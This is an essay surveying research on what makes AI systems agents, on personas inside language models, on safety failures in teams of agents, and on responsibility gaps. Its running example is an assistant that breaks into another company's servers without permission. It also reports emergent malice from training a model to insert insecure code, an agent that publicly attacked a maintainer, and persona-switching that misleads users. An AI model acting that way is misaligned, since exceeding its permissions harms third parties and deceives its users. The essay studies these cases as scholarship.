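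"Discovering Agents" (Kenton et al., 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, if its actions affected the world differently. A rock in a pipe is not an agent under this definition, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse on the middle of three icy squares. It can go left or right, and it ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the other side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, and otherwise on the left. If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it goes left, the probability is 0.30. The experimenter then puts the cheese on the left nine times out of ten and gives the mouse time to find out. If the mouse starts going left, its policy depends on where the cheese usually is. A mouse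 that wants cheese should also reverse its choice if the ice becomes so slippery that it usually lands on the wrong side.

Another intervention distinguishes what the mouse wants from what it uses to get it. The experimenter makes the supply of cheese independent of where the mouse stands. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues built these steps into an algorithm that uses the results of such experiments to label some variables as decisions and others as goals. They prove that the labels are correct under several assumptions, including that every agent present is ideal, meaning that it maximises expected utility in all circumstances.

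A thermostat on its own fails the test. If someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold, making the room colder. But if the designers had known about the change, they would probably have built the thermostat differently. The thermostat together with the process that created it therefore passes the test.

Kenton and colleagues come to a similar conclusion about systems trained by reward, in which a program tries out actions and the training procedure reinforces those that score well. If the developer retrains such a system in a world where its actions have different effects, it will learn a different policy, so the training process counts as an agent. The finished policy generally does not, because it no longer changes. This seems right to me for simple systems, but it means that much of their goal-directedness comes from the process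 that made them.

Alice's assistant is harder to classify. Its model's weights do not change while it works, but if it read on the screen that the document had moved to another site, it would probably go there instead. Kenton and colleagues note that it is easy to tell a human in ordinary language that an action now has a different effect, and by that standard the assistant may count as an agent. But one could also say that it follows a single fixed rule throughout, and that the message is just another input to the rule.

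The test can also expose mistakes in a safety argument. Tom Everitt and others had proposed a recommender system that maximises the clicks a model of the user predicts, rather than actual clicks, so that it would have no incentive to change people's opinions. In *Discovering when an agent is present in a system*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) reply that whether this works depends on where the model comes from. If the developer builds it from past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations will change the predictions, and through them the system's policy. The system would then be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way. They recommend using causal diagrams to find such risks before training begins.

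### Measuring goal-directedness

The causal test gives a yes-or-no answer and requires someone to label certain variables, such as the slipperiness of the ice, as "mechanisms". In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) object that the same mouse can count as an agent or not depending on these labels. They return to Dennett's idea of prediction and quantify it as maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming it has a certain goal than by guessing at random.

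Let the goal be a utility function U. A system may pursue U well or badly, so for every achievable level of expected utility, MacDermott and colleagues take the policy that reaches this level and is otherwise as random as possible. (Entropy is a measure of randomness.) For a single decision, such a policy chooses action d in situation s with a probability proportional to

exp(β × E[U | d, s]),

where E[U | d, s] is the expected utility of the action. If β is 0, all actions are equally likely, and as β grows, the policy chooses the best action more and more reliably. Call the set of all these policies Π_U, and let π be the policy that the system actually follows. Then

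MEG_U(π) = max over π′ in Π_U of E_π [ Σ ( log π′(D | s) − log(1/n) ) ].

The sum runs over the system's decisions D, n is the number of options at each one, and E_π is the average over what the system actually does. The first logarithm scores the predictions made by assuming the goal, and the second scores random guesses.

Suppose a mouse sees where the cheese is and walks towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives that move a probability of 0.8, and its average score is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing scores log 0.5 = −0.69, so MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has an MEG of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random has an MEG of 0. MEG is also 0 for any system with respect to a goal it cannot affect.

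MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure, MEG, in a small grid world with a cliff and a wind that sometimes blows the program off course. When they raised the rate of random moves from 10% to 90%, MEG for the reward fell from 2.4 to almost zero. When they widened the target from one square to three, MEG for the best policy fell from 37.8 to 16.8 (with four squares it was 18.9), because success at an easier task is weaker evidence of trying. When they instead calculated MEG for whatever goal fitted best, the score stayed above 30. The program always went for the nearest target squares, so it looked more strongly directed at that narrower goal than at the one its reward described.

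The rewired thermostat shows how MEG differs from the causal test. In a simplified version with a single decision, a thermostat that always moves the temperature towards the setting gets the maximum score. After the rewiring it always moves the temperature away from the setting and still gets the maximum score, because MEG gives the same score to a system that reliably defeats a goal as to one that reliably serves it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that such systems could get a negative score instead. MEG also describes behaviour only in the conditions where it was measured, so they suggest combining it with interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues.

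The result also depends on which variables the evaluator measures. Any deterministic system is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, so computing MEG for a language model with respect to the text it writes would be pointless. An evaluator who tested Alice's assistant only for how reliably it booked classes would learn nothing about a tendency to get into servers. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat a low score as a lack of evidence of goal-directedness, because the evaluator may have measured the wrong variables.

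### Does agency depend on the observer?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that no definition can avoid such choices. They start from four properties that philosophers and biologists commonly require of an agent: it has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to that goal. For each property, they argue, one has to make a commitment before one can tell whether a system has it. They call the four commitments together a reference frame.

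The boundary between an agent and its surroundings is the easiest case. Niels Bohr's example was a person holding a stick, which can be counted as part of the person or part of the surroundings. The source of action also matters, since a bird flaps its own wings, whereas a wall falls because a wrecking ball hits it. Abel and colleagues use the causal test to make this distinction precise, but Kenton and colleagues themselves accept that its result depends on which variables the model includes. For example, if the model leaves out a decision, the algorithm may label one of that decision's effects as the decision.

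Defining agents by their goals raises the old problem of the twitching creature. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can have the goal of doing so, and ruling out this case as trivial requires some principle. Whether a system adapts depends on what counts as a change. A program that maps each situation to an action behaves differently across situations but does the same thing whenever a situation recurs. The example of Alice's assistant and the message on the screen raises this difficulty.

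| Property | One frame for Alice's assistant | Another frame |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | The language model | The model with its browser tool |
| Source of action | The assistant chose to break in | Alice's request set everything in motion |
| Goal | Get Alice into the class | Finish whatever task it has |
| Adaptation | It changed its plan when Z's service was down | It applied one fixed rule to a new input |

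The argument is philosophical, and Abel and colleagues leave a formal definition of frames, and a proof, to later work. Their four cases also differ in strength. Choosing a boundary is partly just specifying which system one is talking about, as they acknowledge. Dependence on a frame also does not make every answer equally good. Speed depends on a frame too, since a driver is at rest relative to her own seat, but a court can still find that she was speeding because the law measures speed relative to the road. There is no comparable agreement on which frame to use for agency.

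Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) are more sceptical, concluding in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness is not an objective, measurable property, and that a score like MEG shows only how well a formal model fits a system. Some of their objections to MEG are not very damaging. For example, they imagine a mouse in a grid without cheese, where wandering at random is as good a way of getting cheese as any other. But MEG is then zero for every behaviour, which seems right, since nothing the mouse does there is evidence that it wants cheese.

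The point about granularity is harder to answer. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin, and a mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Behaviour often fits all of these equally well. "Book the class" and "book the class within the limits Alice set" also predict the same clicks on an ordinary night. Their predictions differ only when something like the outage occurs, and Alice would care about that difference. Experiments can rule out some descriptions of a goal, but there will always be finer ones that nobody has tested.

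Rajcic and Søgaard add that the calculations become intractable when agents respond to one another. If one mouse sees another walk away from the cheese, it has to work out whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Looking inside the system may not help either. The two researchers trained up to 1,000 simple classifiers, each on one of two tasks, and then trained another program to tell from the weights which task each classifier had learned. It did no better than chance. This is evidence against reading goals from the raw weights of small models, but it doesn't settle whether researchers could find them in the internal activity of a large one. Rajcic and Søgaard would prefer to watch how agents behave in realistic simulations, without assuming that they have internal goals.

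The best reply to both papers is that some frames predict better than others. The function that rewards Alice's assistant for one exact sequence of clicks fits the past perfectly, but an observer can write it only after the clicks have happened, and it doesn't help predict what the assistant will do next. The description "it is trying to complete the booking" does help. If the class website started asking for a date of birth, one would expect the assistant to look for Alice's. Although the observer chooses the description, that choice doesn't determine whether its predictions come true. The observer can commit to the description in advance and check it against new situations, and other people can repeat the check.

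Neither paper rejects this reply. Abel and colleagues suggest predictive power as one possible principle for choosing a frame, and Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if their users state the assumptions. But predictive power will not always favor a single frame, because people need different predictions. An engineer who wants to know why a tool failed may do best with a different description from a customer who wants to know what the assistant will buy.

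### Graded profiles

Some papers describe agency by several characteristics instead of a single verdict or score. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Alan Chan and others, 2023) lists four that tend to make a system more agentic: its designers did not specify how it should reach its goal, it affects the world without a person in between, it behaves as though it pursued a goal, and it plans over long periods. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, 2025) grades systems on autonomy, efficacy (how much they can affect their environment), the complexity of their goals, and generality. The grades together form an "agentic profile".

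Profiles do not escape the problem of frames, because somebody still has to set the scales, but they separate properties that a single label combines. A Go program plans far ahead but affects only the board, while Alice's assistant may plan less well but can act directly on other people's computers. Profiles also make it easier to connect a system's agency with people's decisions. For example, Y could have reduced the assistant's efficacy without changing the model by blocking it from every site except the booking site.

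### Agency without blame

A mouse looking for cheese can pass the causal test and get the highest possible MEG score for its choice, but people would not blame it for that choice. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts the causal definition but calls it "functional agency" to make clear that it concerns what a system does, not what it experiences. The paper also observes that AI researchers generally set looser conditions for machine agency than people do for human agency.

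One missing condition is an understanding of norms. Blame normally requires that someone could recognise an action as wrong or forbidden. Abel and colleagues call their third property "normativity", but they mean that the system has some goal or standard that regulates its behaviour, and a thermostat's setting would qualify. A test for understanding norms would have to vary the rules and keep the effects the same. If Alice had told the assistant never to enter a computer without permission, would it have left Z's servers alone, even though a break-in would still have got the data? A system that adapted perfectly to the effects of its actions but ignored every prohibition would still be an agent by the causal test.

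The definitions are also too coarse to capture what an agent takes itself to be doing. McGregor and colleagues admit this about their own framework, using the example of someone who believes that a jar holds seven biscuits but not that the square of their number is 49. Both beliefs describe the same state of the world, so the framework cannot separate them. Such differences are often decisive for blame. "Fetching Alice's details" and "breaking into Z's servers" describe the same event at midnight, but a person who knew only the first description would have a much better excuse.

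None of the definitions requires that a system be able to answer for its conduct. Researchers have built formal accounts of intention and blameworthiness on top of these causal models, and some philosophers think that the standing to be blamed comes from a community instead of from any property of the system. Either way, moving from agency to blame requires a further argument. Y could show that its assistant met every definition from Russell and Norvig's to MacDermott's without reducing Y's own responsibility, and Chan and his co-authors warn against treating an algorithmic system's agency as a reason to absolve the people behind it.

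## Which part of an AI system is the agent

When people say that Alice's assistant broke into Z's servers, "assistant" could refer to several things. It could mean the trained weights, the numbers that determine what the model writes, which produced every step of the plan. It could mean the helpful character in whose voice the plan was written, or the single conversation that began with Alice's request. It could also include the browser tool that turned the plan into clicks. If Y had used a team of models, one might have made the plan and another carried it out. Abel and colleagues would say that the agent's boundary depends on the frame, but the choice still affects who is blamed, because different companies and people supply the parts.

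### The weights or the conversation

*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reviews the candidates that philosophers have proposed for the mind in a language model, if there is one. The weights are the most obvious candidate, but the same weights serve a huge number of conversations at once and do not change in any of them. The weights that produced the plan for the break-in may have been used at the same time to show somebody else how to secure a server. The philosopher David Chalmers rejects the weights partly because the behaviour varies so much between conversations that no single set of beliefs and desires fits it. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because a company may process successive messages of one conversation on machines in different states, and one chip can work on many conversations at a time.

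Another candidate is the conversation, meaning the model as it runs on one exchange, wherever the computing happens. Beckmann and Butlin defend this view on the grounds that a model stores intermediate results for every word it processes and uses them to produce later words, so more than the visible text carries over. When researchers asked Anthropic's model Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", internal activity representing "rabbit" appeared before the line began and steered the words towards that ending.

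Some services switch a conversation from one model to another partway through. The new model gets the text but has to compute its own intermediate results, so it might end the line with "habit" instead. Chalmers would still count one individual, while Beckmann and Butlin count two. If Y's service had switched models just after the plan appeared, Beckmann and Butlin's view would imply that one individual made the plan and another read it in the transcript and carried out the break-in.

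### From role-play to the Assistant

As Beckmann and Butlin recount, the pseudonymous writer Janus in 2022 and Murray Shanahan and others in 2023 described a language model as a simulator that can play any number of characters. It might continue one text as a physician and another as a Shakespearean villain. This older account makes it hard to find any agent at all, because the simulator is very unlike a person and the characters are gone when the text ends.

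*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) holds that a language model can produce many characters, or personas, but that users mostly deal with one, the Assistant. The language model learns to produce personas when a developer trains it to predict text. To continue a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants, for example, it has to represent what each of them knows and wants. The developer then trains it on dialogues between a user and an assistant, which refines the Assistant persona. According to the paper, one can largely predict the system's behaviour from this persona's traits.

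This would explain why a model trained to put security holes into code also began to express a wish to harm people. Marks and colleagues reason that someone who sabotages code is likely to be malicious in other ways, so the training pushed the Assistant towards that kind of character. The wider change did not occur when the training prompts openly asked for insecure code, presumably because a nice person might write insecure code on request.

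The Assistant, the character the model plays, may or may not be the only agent in the system. On the operating system view, it is, and the rest of the model merely works out what the character would do. On the "shoggoth" view, named after a monster in horror fiction, the model has alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant only to serve them. On the router view, which falls between these two, training creates a simple mechanism that switches between personas to serve a purpose none of them has.

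Suppose a model can play one persona who knows about events up to 2025 and another whose knowledge stops in 2020. If its developer trains it to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to switch to the less informed persona whenever the Olympics come up. This would mislead the user even though neither persona had lied, so the blame would fall on the training rather than on a dishonest persona.

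An experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows how hard it is to tell these views apart. The model received a user's message that broke off just before the result of a coin flip. One result would assign Claude a dice problem, which it tends to prefer, and the other a program for poisoning a city's water. The model continued the message with the result leading to the dice problem 88% of the time, and with the other result 1% of the time. It showed the same tendency across 50 versions, while the base model, before assistant training, was typically near 50%. Since the coin flip was in the user's message, the model was not writing as the Assistant. The model itself may have preferences, or the Assistant's traits may affect everything the model writes, and Marks and colleagues do not think the experiment settles which.

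### Personas inside the model

The case for treating personas as agents would be stronger if researchers could find them inside the model, and to some extent they can. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait, such as malice or sycophancy. Researchers can bring out the trait by adding activity in that direction, or suppress it by subtracting activity. Beckmann and Butlin describe a study in which Lu and others had three open models play 275 characters. The internal activity varied mainly along a few dimensions (in one model, four of them accounted for 70% of the variation), and the most important ran from ordinary assistants, teachers and librarians to ghosts and demons. During a long conversation about a model's own experience, its activity drifted away from the assistant end and its replies began to include claims that it was conscious.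 These claims stopped when the researchers held its activity near the assistant end.

Beckmann and Butlin then investigated how such a persona lasts from one turn to the next. They took a conversation in which the model Qwen 3 32B had drifted in this way and changed only the stored results from the model's own earlier turns, leaving the text as it was. When asked ten times who it was, the unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, while the edited one always called itself a "language model". This was a small experiment on one model, but it suggests that a persona is more than a style a reader sees in the transcript.

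They propose two more candidates for the mind. One is a persona within a single conversation, so a complete change of character creates a new individual. The other is a persona wherever a given model produces it, so everyone who talks to the same Assistant talks to the same individual. Suppose that Y's assistant broke into another company's server the next night, in a new conversation for another customer. That would be a second offence if the individual is the shared persona, but a first offence if it is the persona within that conversation.

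There are good objections to both. The railway worker Phineas Gage changed radically after an iron rod went through his head, yet people usually regard him as the same man. A persona that emerges halfway through a conversation can also draw on everything the model stored before. A shared persona, however, remembers nothing between conversations. It would also need fairly sharp boundaries inside the model, because otherwise nobody could tell whether the same persona had returned. Beckmann and Butlin have only partial evidence for such boundaries.

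### Can one recognise the persona in the text?

Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, tested whether the persona or the model that produced a text can be identified from the text. They used 145,090 posts and comments from simulated social networks in which five open models took turns playing 43 personas. The personas came from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and each prompt contained a name, a self-description and up to five old posts. A simple classifier based on words and short strings of letters identified the model with 92% accuracy and the persona with 32.6%.

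These figures are not directly comparable because a random guess would be right about 20% of the time among five models but only 2.3% of the time among 43 personas. The classifier beat chance by a larger factor on personas. Roytburg and Ippolito also averaged the texts for each combination of model and persona, and found that the most similar other combination had the same model in 92% of cases. This is better evidence that the model matters more than the persona, although each combination had up to 42 possible matches with the same model and only up to four with the same persona.

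The test measures style, and a recognisable style does not show what made a decision. The personas were also roles assigned by a prompt, which Beckmann and Butlin consider much shallower than the Assistant. For instance, a helpful assistant playing Voldemort still refuses harmful requests. The phrases that identified the models, such as GLM-4's "resonates deeply", may even come from each model's Assistant rather than from the assigned role. So the result is a reason not to treat a name and biography in a prompt as a separate agent, but it hardly affects the case for the Assistant as the agent.

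### What each boundary implies for blame

The boundaries direct attention to different people, and each suggests an experiment in which one part of the system changes and the rest stays the same:

| What acted | Who attracts the blame | What would support this boundary |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | The developer | The model breaks in under many different prompts, personas and scaffolds |
| The persona | Whoever wrote the prompt | Changing only the persona stops the break-ins |
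| The conversation | Y and Alice, who supplied its contents | The break-in depends on what came earlier in the exchange |
| The weights with the scaffold | Whoever connected the tools | The same model behaves differently with other tools or approval steps |
| A team | Whoever divided the work | The same model behaves better alone |

The second column is only a starting point. The Assistant persona is largely the developer's work, so blaming the persona may lead back to the developer as well as to Y's prompt. The experiments could also support several rows at once, since a break-in may require both a reckless model and a tool without limits. Researchers can look for internal evidence too. Beckmann and Butlin say that persona views would gain support if researchers found belief-like or desire-like states that work differently under different personas, and lose support if they found that such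 states were the same under all of them.

Gardner and Baulin would probably reject every row. In *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (2025), they describe language-model agents as a facade over mathematical operations and worry that words like "planning" hide the mechanism. If they are right, only people can be blamed. But research on persona vectors examines the mechanism. If changing a model's internal activity along one direction changes how it behaves in many situations, talking about its persona need not hide the mechanism.

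How much the boundary matters also depends on why one asks. *The Pando Problem* illustrates this with Pando, a grove of genetically identical aspens that one can count as a single organism or as many trees. In law, *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) distinguishes "thin" identification, which connects an AI's action to a human, from "thick" identification, which finds a unit with stable, coherent goals. If Z only wants compensation from Y, thin identification is enough, and nobody has to decide whether the weights or the persona broke in.

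Arbel and colleagues think that the law will also need to deter AI systems directly, because no person fully controls the goals that emerge from training, prompts and stored memories. A penalty works only if it affects the goals of whatever did the harm. They imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, and Anna always gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter her. If both are happy as long as either gets what she wants, deterring them requires punishing them together. Similarly, shutting down one conversation would have little deterrent effect if all conversations with a model shared the same goals. This argument assumes that AI systems have goals stable enough for penalties to influence, which the experiments in the table would have to show, among other things.

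### Responsibility in teams of agents

Teams allow a fairly clean test because an experimenter can keep the weights the same and change only the organisation. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same tasks to single agents and to teams, using each of five Claude models. In the software tasks, the basic team had a manager and eight coders. The manager split the work into eight parts, and the coders could not message one another.

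One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It could not meet both targets, so the agents had to choose between them. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and five points or less with the other two models.

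Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. To measure this, they had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data and whether any had noticed harm to patients. If an agent had noticed harm, the model also recorded whether any agent tried to fix the problem, passed it to someone else or explained it away. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than basic teams. Adjusting statistically for testing, noticing and fixing reduced the difference to 4 points, so these behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap. The adjustment cannot rule out that something else about teams affected both the checking and the result. An agent that stays within its assigned part is doing what people usually want, so the coders were not necessarily careless.

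Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole program did not reliably help. Neither did having agents review each other's work, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Naming one coder as safety lead and letting it change any file worked better, raising the score by 26 points on average. A document in which the manager set out the safety requirements raised it by 15 points, apparently by making the coders more cautious, since they tested no more than before. The lead and the document together raised it by 32 points, and only this combination reliably brought teams up to the level of single agents.

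The other tasks gave less clear results. When the agents built a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation but attract views, teams did worse by 12 to 17 points with four models, but by only 3 points with Mythos Preview. The combination helped again, although diffusion of responsibility consistently explained part of the gap only with Opus 4.7. In ten consulting tasks, some for clients who wanted help with things like getting around sanctions, another model rated proposals from teams running on Opus 4.1 as less ethical than a single agent's. When the teams had an independent ethics lead, their proposals were rated more ethical than the single agent's. Nobody knows yet whether the remedies work for other companies' models.

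The sepsis results make it harder for a deployer to blame only the weights, because the same weights did much better in a different arrangement. A developer's tests of a single agent would not have revealed the problem, and whoever set up the team could have named a safety lead. That job would make the lead responsible for the patients, as the captain in Hart's story was responsible for his passengers, but it would not settle whether anyone could blame the lead for a missed case.

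## Philosophical arguments about whether anyone is responsible

When a team of agents builds a program that misses cases of sepsis, one can still ask who should have organised the team differently. Some philosophers argue that when a machine that learns causes harm, there may be nobody who is responsible, even though somebody seems to deserve blame. This idea, known as the responsibility gap, goes back to Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). Its best-known version is in Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007), about weapons that choose their own targets.

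### The argument for a gap

Put together, their reasoning has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A person is to blame for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it and knew enough about it.
2. The people who build and use a learning machine lack this control and knowledge for some of what it does.
3. The machine itself cannot be to blame.
4. There is nobody else to blame.
5. So for some of the harm that learning machines cause, nobody is to blame.

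Matthias uses the example of an operating manual to explain the loss of control. A manual describes what a device will do, and by using the device, the operator accepts responsibility for its normal operation. If a candle burns normally and sets fire to her house, she is responsible, but if it explodes, the manufacturer is. Nobody can write such a manual for a machine that changes its own rules after it leaves the factory.

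One of his cases is a lift system that learns the traffic in an office tower by trial and error. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making her or him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach a minimum in the long run, but could not have predicted this wait. The wait also isn't a defect in the usual sense, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors.

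Matthias thinks programmers have lost control in stages. Someone who writes a program line by line can find and correct any mistake in it. A neural network contains no list of what it has learned, so its designer can only test it. In genetic programming, the designer doesn't write the program, because simulated evolution produces it. An agent also acts out of its designer's sight, so she may not hear of a fault until long after it has done damage.

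In Sparrow's example, an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It identified the target correctly and had reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong people, and the more autonomous it is, the less they can predict its choices. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer's orders influenced but did not determine what the aircraft did. The aircraft cannot suffer, so nobody could punish it.

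Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it, and concludes that armies should not use autonomous weapons. Matthias thinks giving up learning machines is unrealistic and wants morality and law to adapt.

They also differ on what creates the responsibility gap. For Matthias, it is enough that people cannot predict or control the machine. Sparrow accepts that an officer who fires long-range artillery is responsible when a shell lands off target, because he took that risk when he gave the order. An autonomous weapon is different only if it really chooses its targets, and Sparrow leaves open what counts as choosing. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are not fully under their commanders' control but are too young to bear full responsibility. This comparison may weaken his argument, because a commander who sends children into battle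 is surely to blame for the civilians they kill, even if the children made some of the decisions.

### Blame for taking a risk

The artillery example suggests a direct reply to the premise that people lack control and knowledge. *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (Nyholm, 2017) describes a hypothetical dangerous device that runs on a randomising algorithm. Its owner can't predict or control it, but she knows this, so she is responsible for any harm it causes if she uses it anyway.

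Matthias anticipates part of this reply. He allows that the lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but he treats that as a separate point and adds that there may have been no safer system to sell. He also thinks statistics don't help, because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best does not guarantee that a given lift will make no errors. But blame does not normally require that much knowledge. It is enough that a drunk driver knows driving drunk is dangerous, even if he doesn't know whether he will hit anyone.

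It is harder to say how much blame a risk-taker deserves. Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin, whose argument Nyholm discusses, claim that everyone who uses a self-driving car creates the same small risk, and that those whose cars hit somebody are merely unlucky. They would therefore make all users share the cost through a tax or compulsory insurance. This would compensate the victims, but it might not satisfy them. John Danaher uses the term "retribution gap" for the remaining problem, which is that people want to see someone punished but nobody is a suitable target.

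The reply also works only for risks that people could have foreseen. Y warned its customers that the assistant might take unexpected actions, but a warning that vague covers everything from a misspelt name to a break-in. If it were enough to make Alice responsible, users would be responsible for whatever their agents did. The same vague knowledge would not be enough to blame Y either. But Y is to blame for not testing enough if reasonable testing would have revealed that the assistant was liable to break into servers. Otherwise, Matthias may be right about this case.

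His strongest examples are machines that keep learning while in use. The weights of Alice's assistant stay fixed while it works, so Y could test the same model its customers would get, though not in every situation where they would use it. Other agents are closer to his examples. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, can edit a file that shapes its own behaviour, according to *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026).

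### Machines under supervision

Nyholm also denies that today's machines act on their own, and he distinguishes several kinds of agency to show why. His example of the simplest kind, taken from the philosopher Philip Pettit, is a robot that looks around a room for objects of a certain shape and puts them in a bucket. A more advanced agent follows rules while pursuing its goal, as a footballer does, and may be supervised by an authority who can stop it or take over. A responsible agent can also understand criticism and either change its conduct or defend it with reasons.

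Nyholm argues that self-driving cars and military robots are agents that work under human authority. People start, supervise and manage them, so he regards the people and the machine as partners in a collaboration that the people lead. On this view, one should ask which of these people is responsible for what the partnership does, and there is much less room for a gap in responsibility.

He illustrates this with two accidents from 2016. When one of Google's self-driving cars hit a bus, Google accepted some responsibility. When a Tesla on autopilot hit a truck and the man in the car died, Tesla maintained that the customer is "always in control and responsible". Both companies then promised to improve their cars. This suggests that Tesla also had some control, since it, unlike the customer, could change how its cars would behave in future.

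This may not be collaboration, because partners normally share an aim and adjust to each other's intentions, and the car may not be capable of either. Nyholm's conclusion could still hold, because someone who uses a machine as a mere instrument is also responsible for how she uses it. The bigger problem is that supervision can fail. Calling Alice her assistant's supervisor doesn't give her control over a break-in that it never asked her about.

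### Could the machine be to blame?

Sparrow considers punishing a robot by docking its wages, locking it up or destroying it, among other ways. He argues that none of these would be punishment unless the robot suffered in a way that could move people to sympathy. People would then owe it something if it turned out to be innocent. But a robot like that would be a moral person, and its destruction in battle would matter as much as a soldier's death, which would defeat the purpose of sending it in a soldier's place.

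The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* challenges the assumption that a machine is not a fit subject of punishment. Blame is also possible without punishment, since people blame the dead, whom they can no longer punish. If Nyholm is right about responsible agency, a machine's responsibility depends on whether it can understand criticism and respond to it, not on whether it can suffer.

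An apology from a language model is poor evidence of understanding, because a model can easily write one. Nguyen and colleagues mention an OpenClaw agent that published an attack on a software maintainer, posted an apology, and immediately went on submitting code to other projects. They count this as a sign that the agent could not learn from consequences. That conclusion is a little hasty, because the offence was the attack, not submitting code. A better test would be whether the agent attacked the next person who rejected its work.

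### Doubts about the gap

Friedman's *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)* sorts replies to the argument into three groups: some deny that there are gaps, some accept them but see no great cause for concern, and some are concerned. Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* belongs to the first group and argues that moral responsibility is a flexible process that can accommodate new technologies. This is plausible for some ways of holding someone responsible. For instance, people can demand an explanation or insist that someone repair the damage without first proving full control and foresight. But a defender of the gap can reply that these practices don't settle the original question of whether anyone deserves blame.

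In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps: what is the problem?* (2022), Peter Königs argues that those who believe in responsibility gaps should say more precisely when they occur and explain why they would be bad. An example from Matthias shows why the first demand matters. A technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias thinks that nobody is responsible and that society bears the loss. If so, a harm for which nobody is to blame may be just an accident, and one needs a reason to treat his example of a lift that learns differently.

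Sparrow has such a reason because his aircraft did something that would be a war crime if a person had done it. The break-in at Z's servers is similar. The assistant had written down why it should have asked first, which makes the break-in different from damage caused by a storm or a worn-out part. People feel that the break-in was a wrong and not only a loss, but this feeling may depend on treating the assistant as a person, which the premise about machines rules out.

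Danaher, who described the retribution gap, now thinks that some gaps are welcome. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* argues that one advantage of autonomous machines is that they let us accept certain gaps. Some decisions are tragic because every option wrongs somebody, and people might reasonably hand these decisions to machines so that nobody has to carry the burden. The argument does not help Y, however, because booking a class did not force anyone to choose between two wrongs.

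Another proposal is to fill the responsibility gap by agreement. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens suggest that a person of high enough standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for what a military robot does. Someone would then have to explain the robot's actions and compensate for the harm. It is less clear that the agreement could make that person blameworthy. Someone who promises in advance to take the blame for a friend's lie may have to suffer the consequences without having lied.

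### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think that the debate has been too narrow. Matthias and Sparrow are concerned with culpability, but people can also fail to explain themselves or to look after what they are supposed to look after. The last column of this table applies the distinction to Alice's case:

| Gap | What is missing | Example | What might help after the class booking |
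|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for the wrong | A car crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented | Clear duties to test, so that neglecting them is a fault |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their actions to others | A doctor who cannot explain a diagnosis that relied on AI | Records that let Y explain the break-in to Alice and Z |
| Public accountability | Public bodies that can explain their decisions to citizens | A government that relies on a private company's system | Outside scrutiny, if a public office had used the assistant |
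| Active responsibility | People who know their duties to prevent harm and are able and willing to fulfil them | Engineers who look only at the technical benefits | Training, time and authority for Y's engineers to raise problems |

The distinction explains why popular remedies solve only part of the problem. If Y had to pay for all damage regardless of fault, Z would be compensated but might never learn what happened. A perfectly readable record of the assistant's reasoning would help explain the damage, but it wouldn't make Y's engineers care about other companies' servers. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use the term "solutionism" for the belief that one technical or legal tool will be enough.

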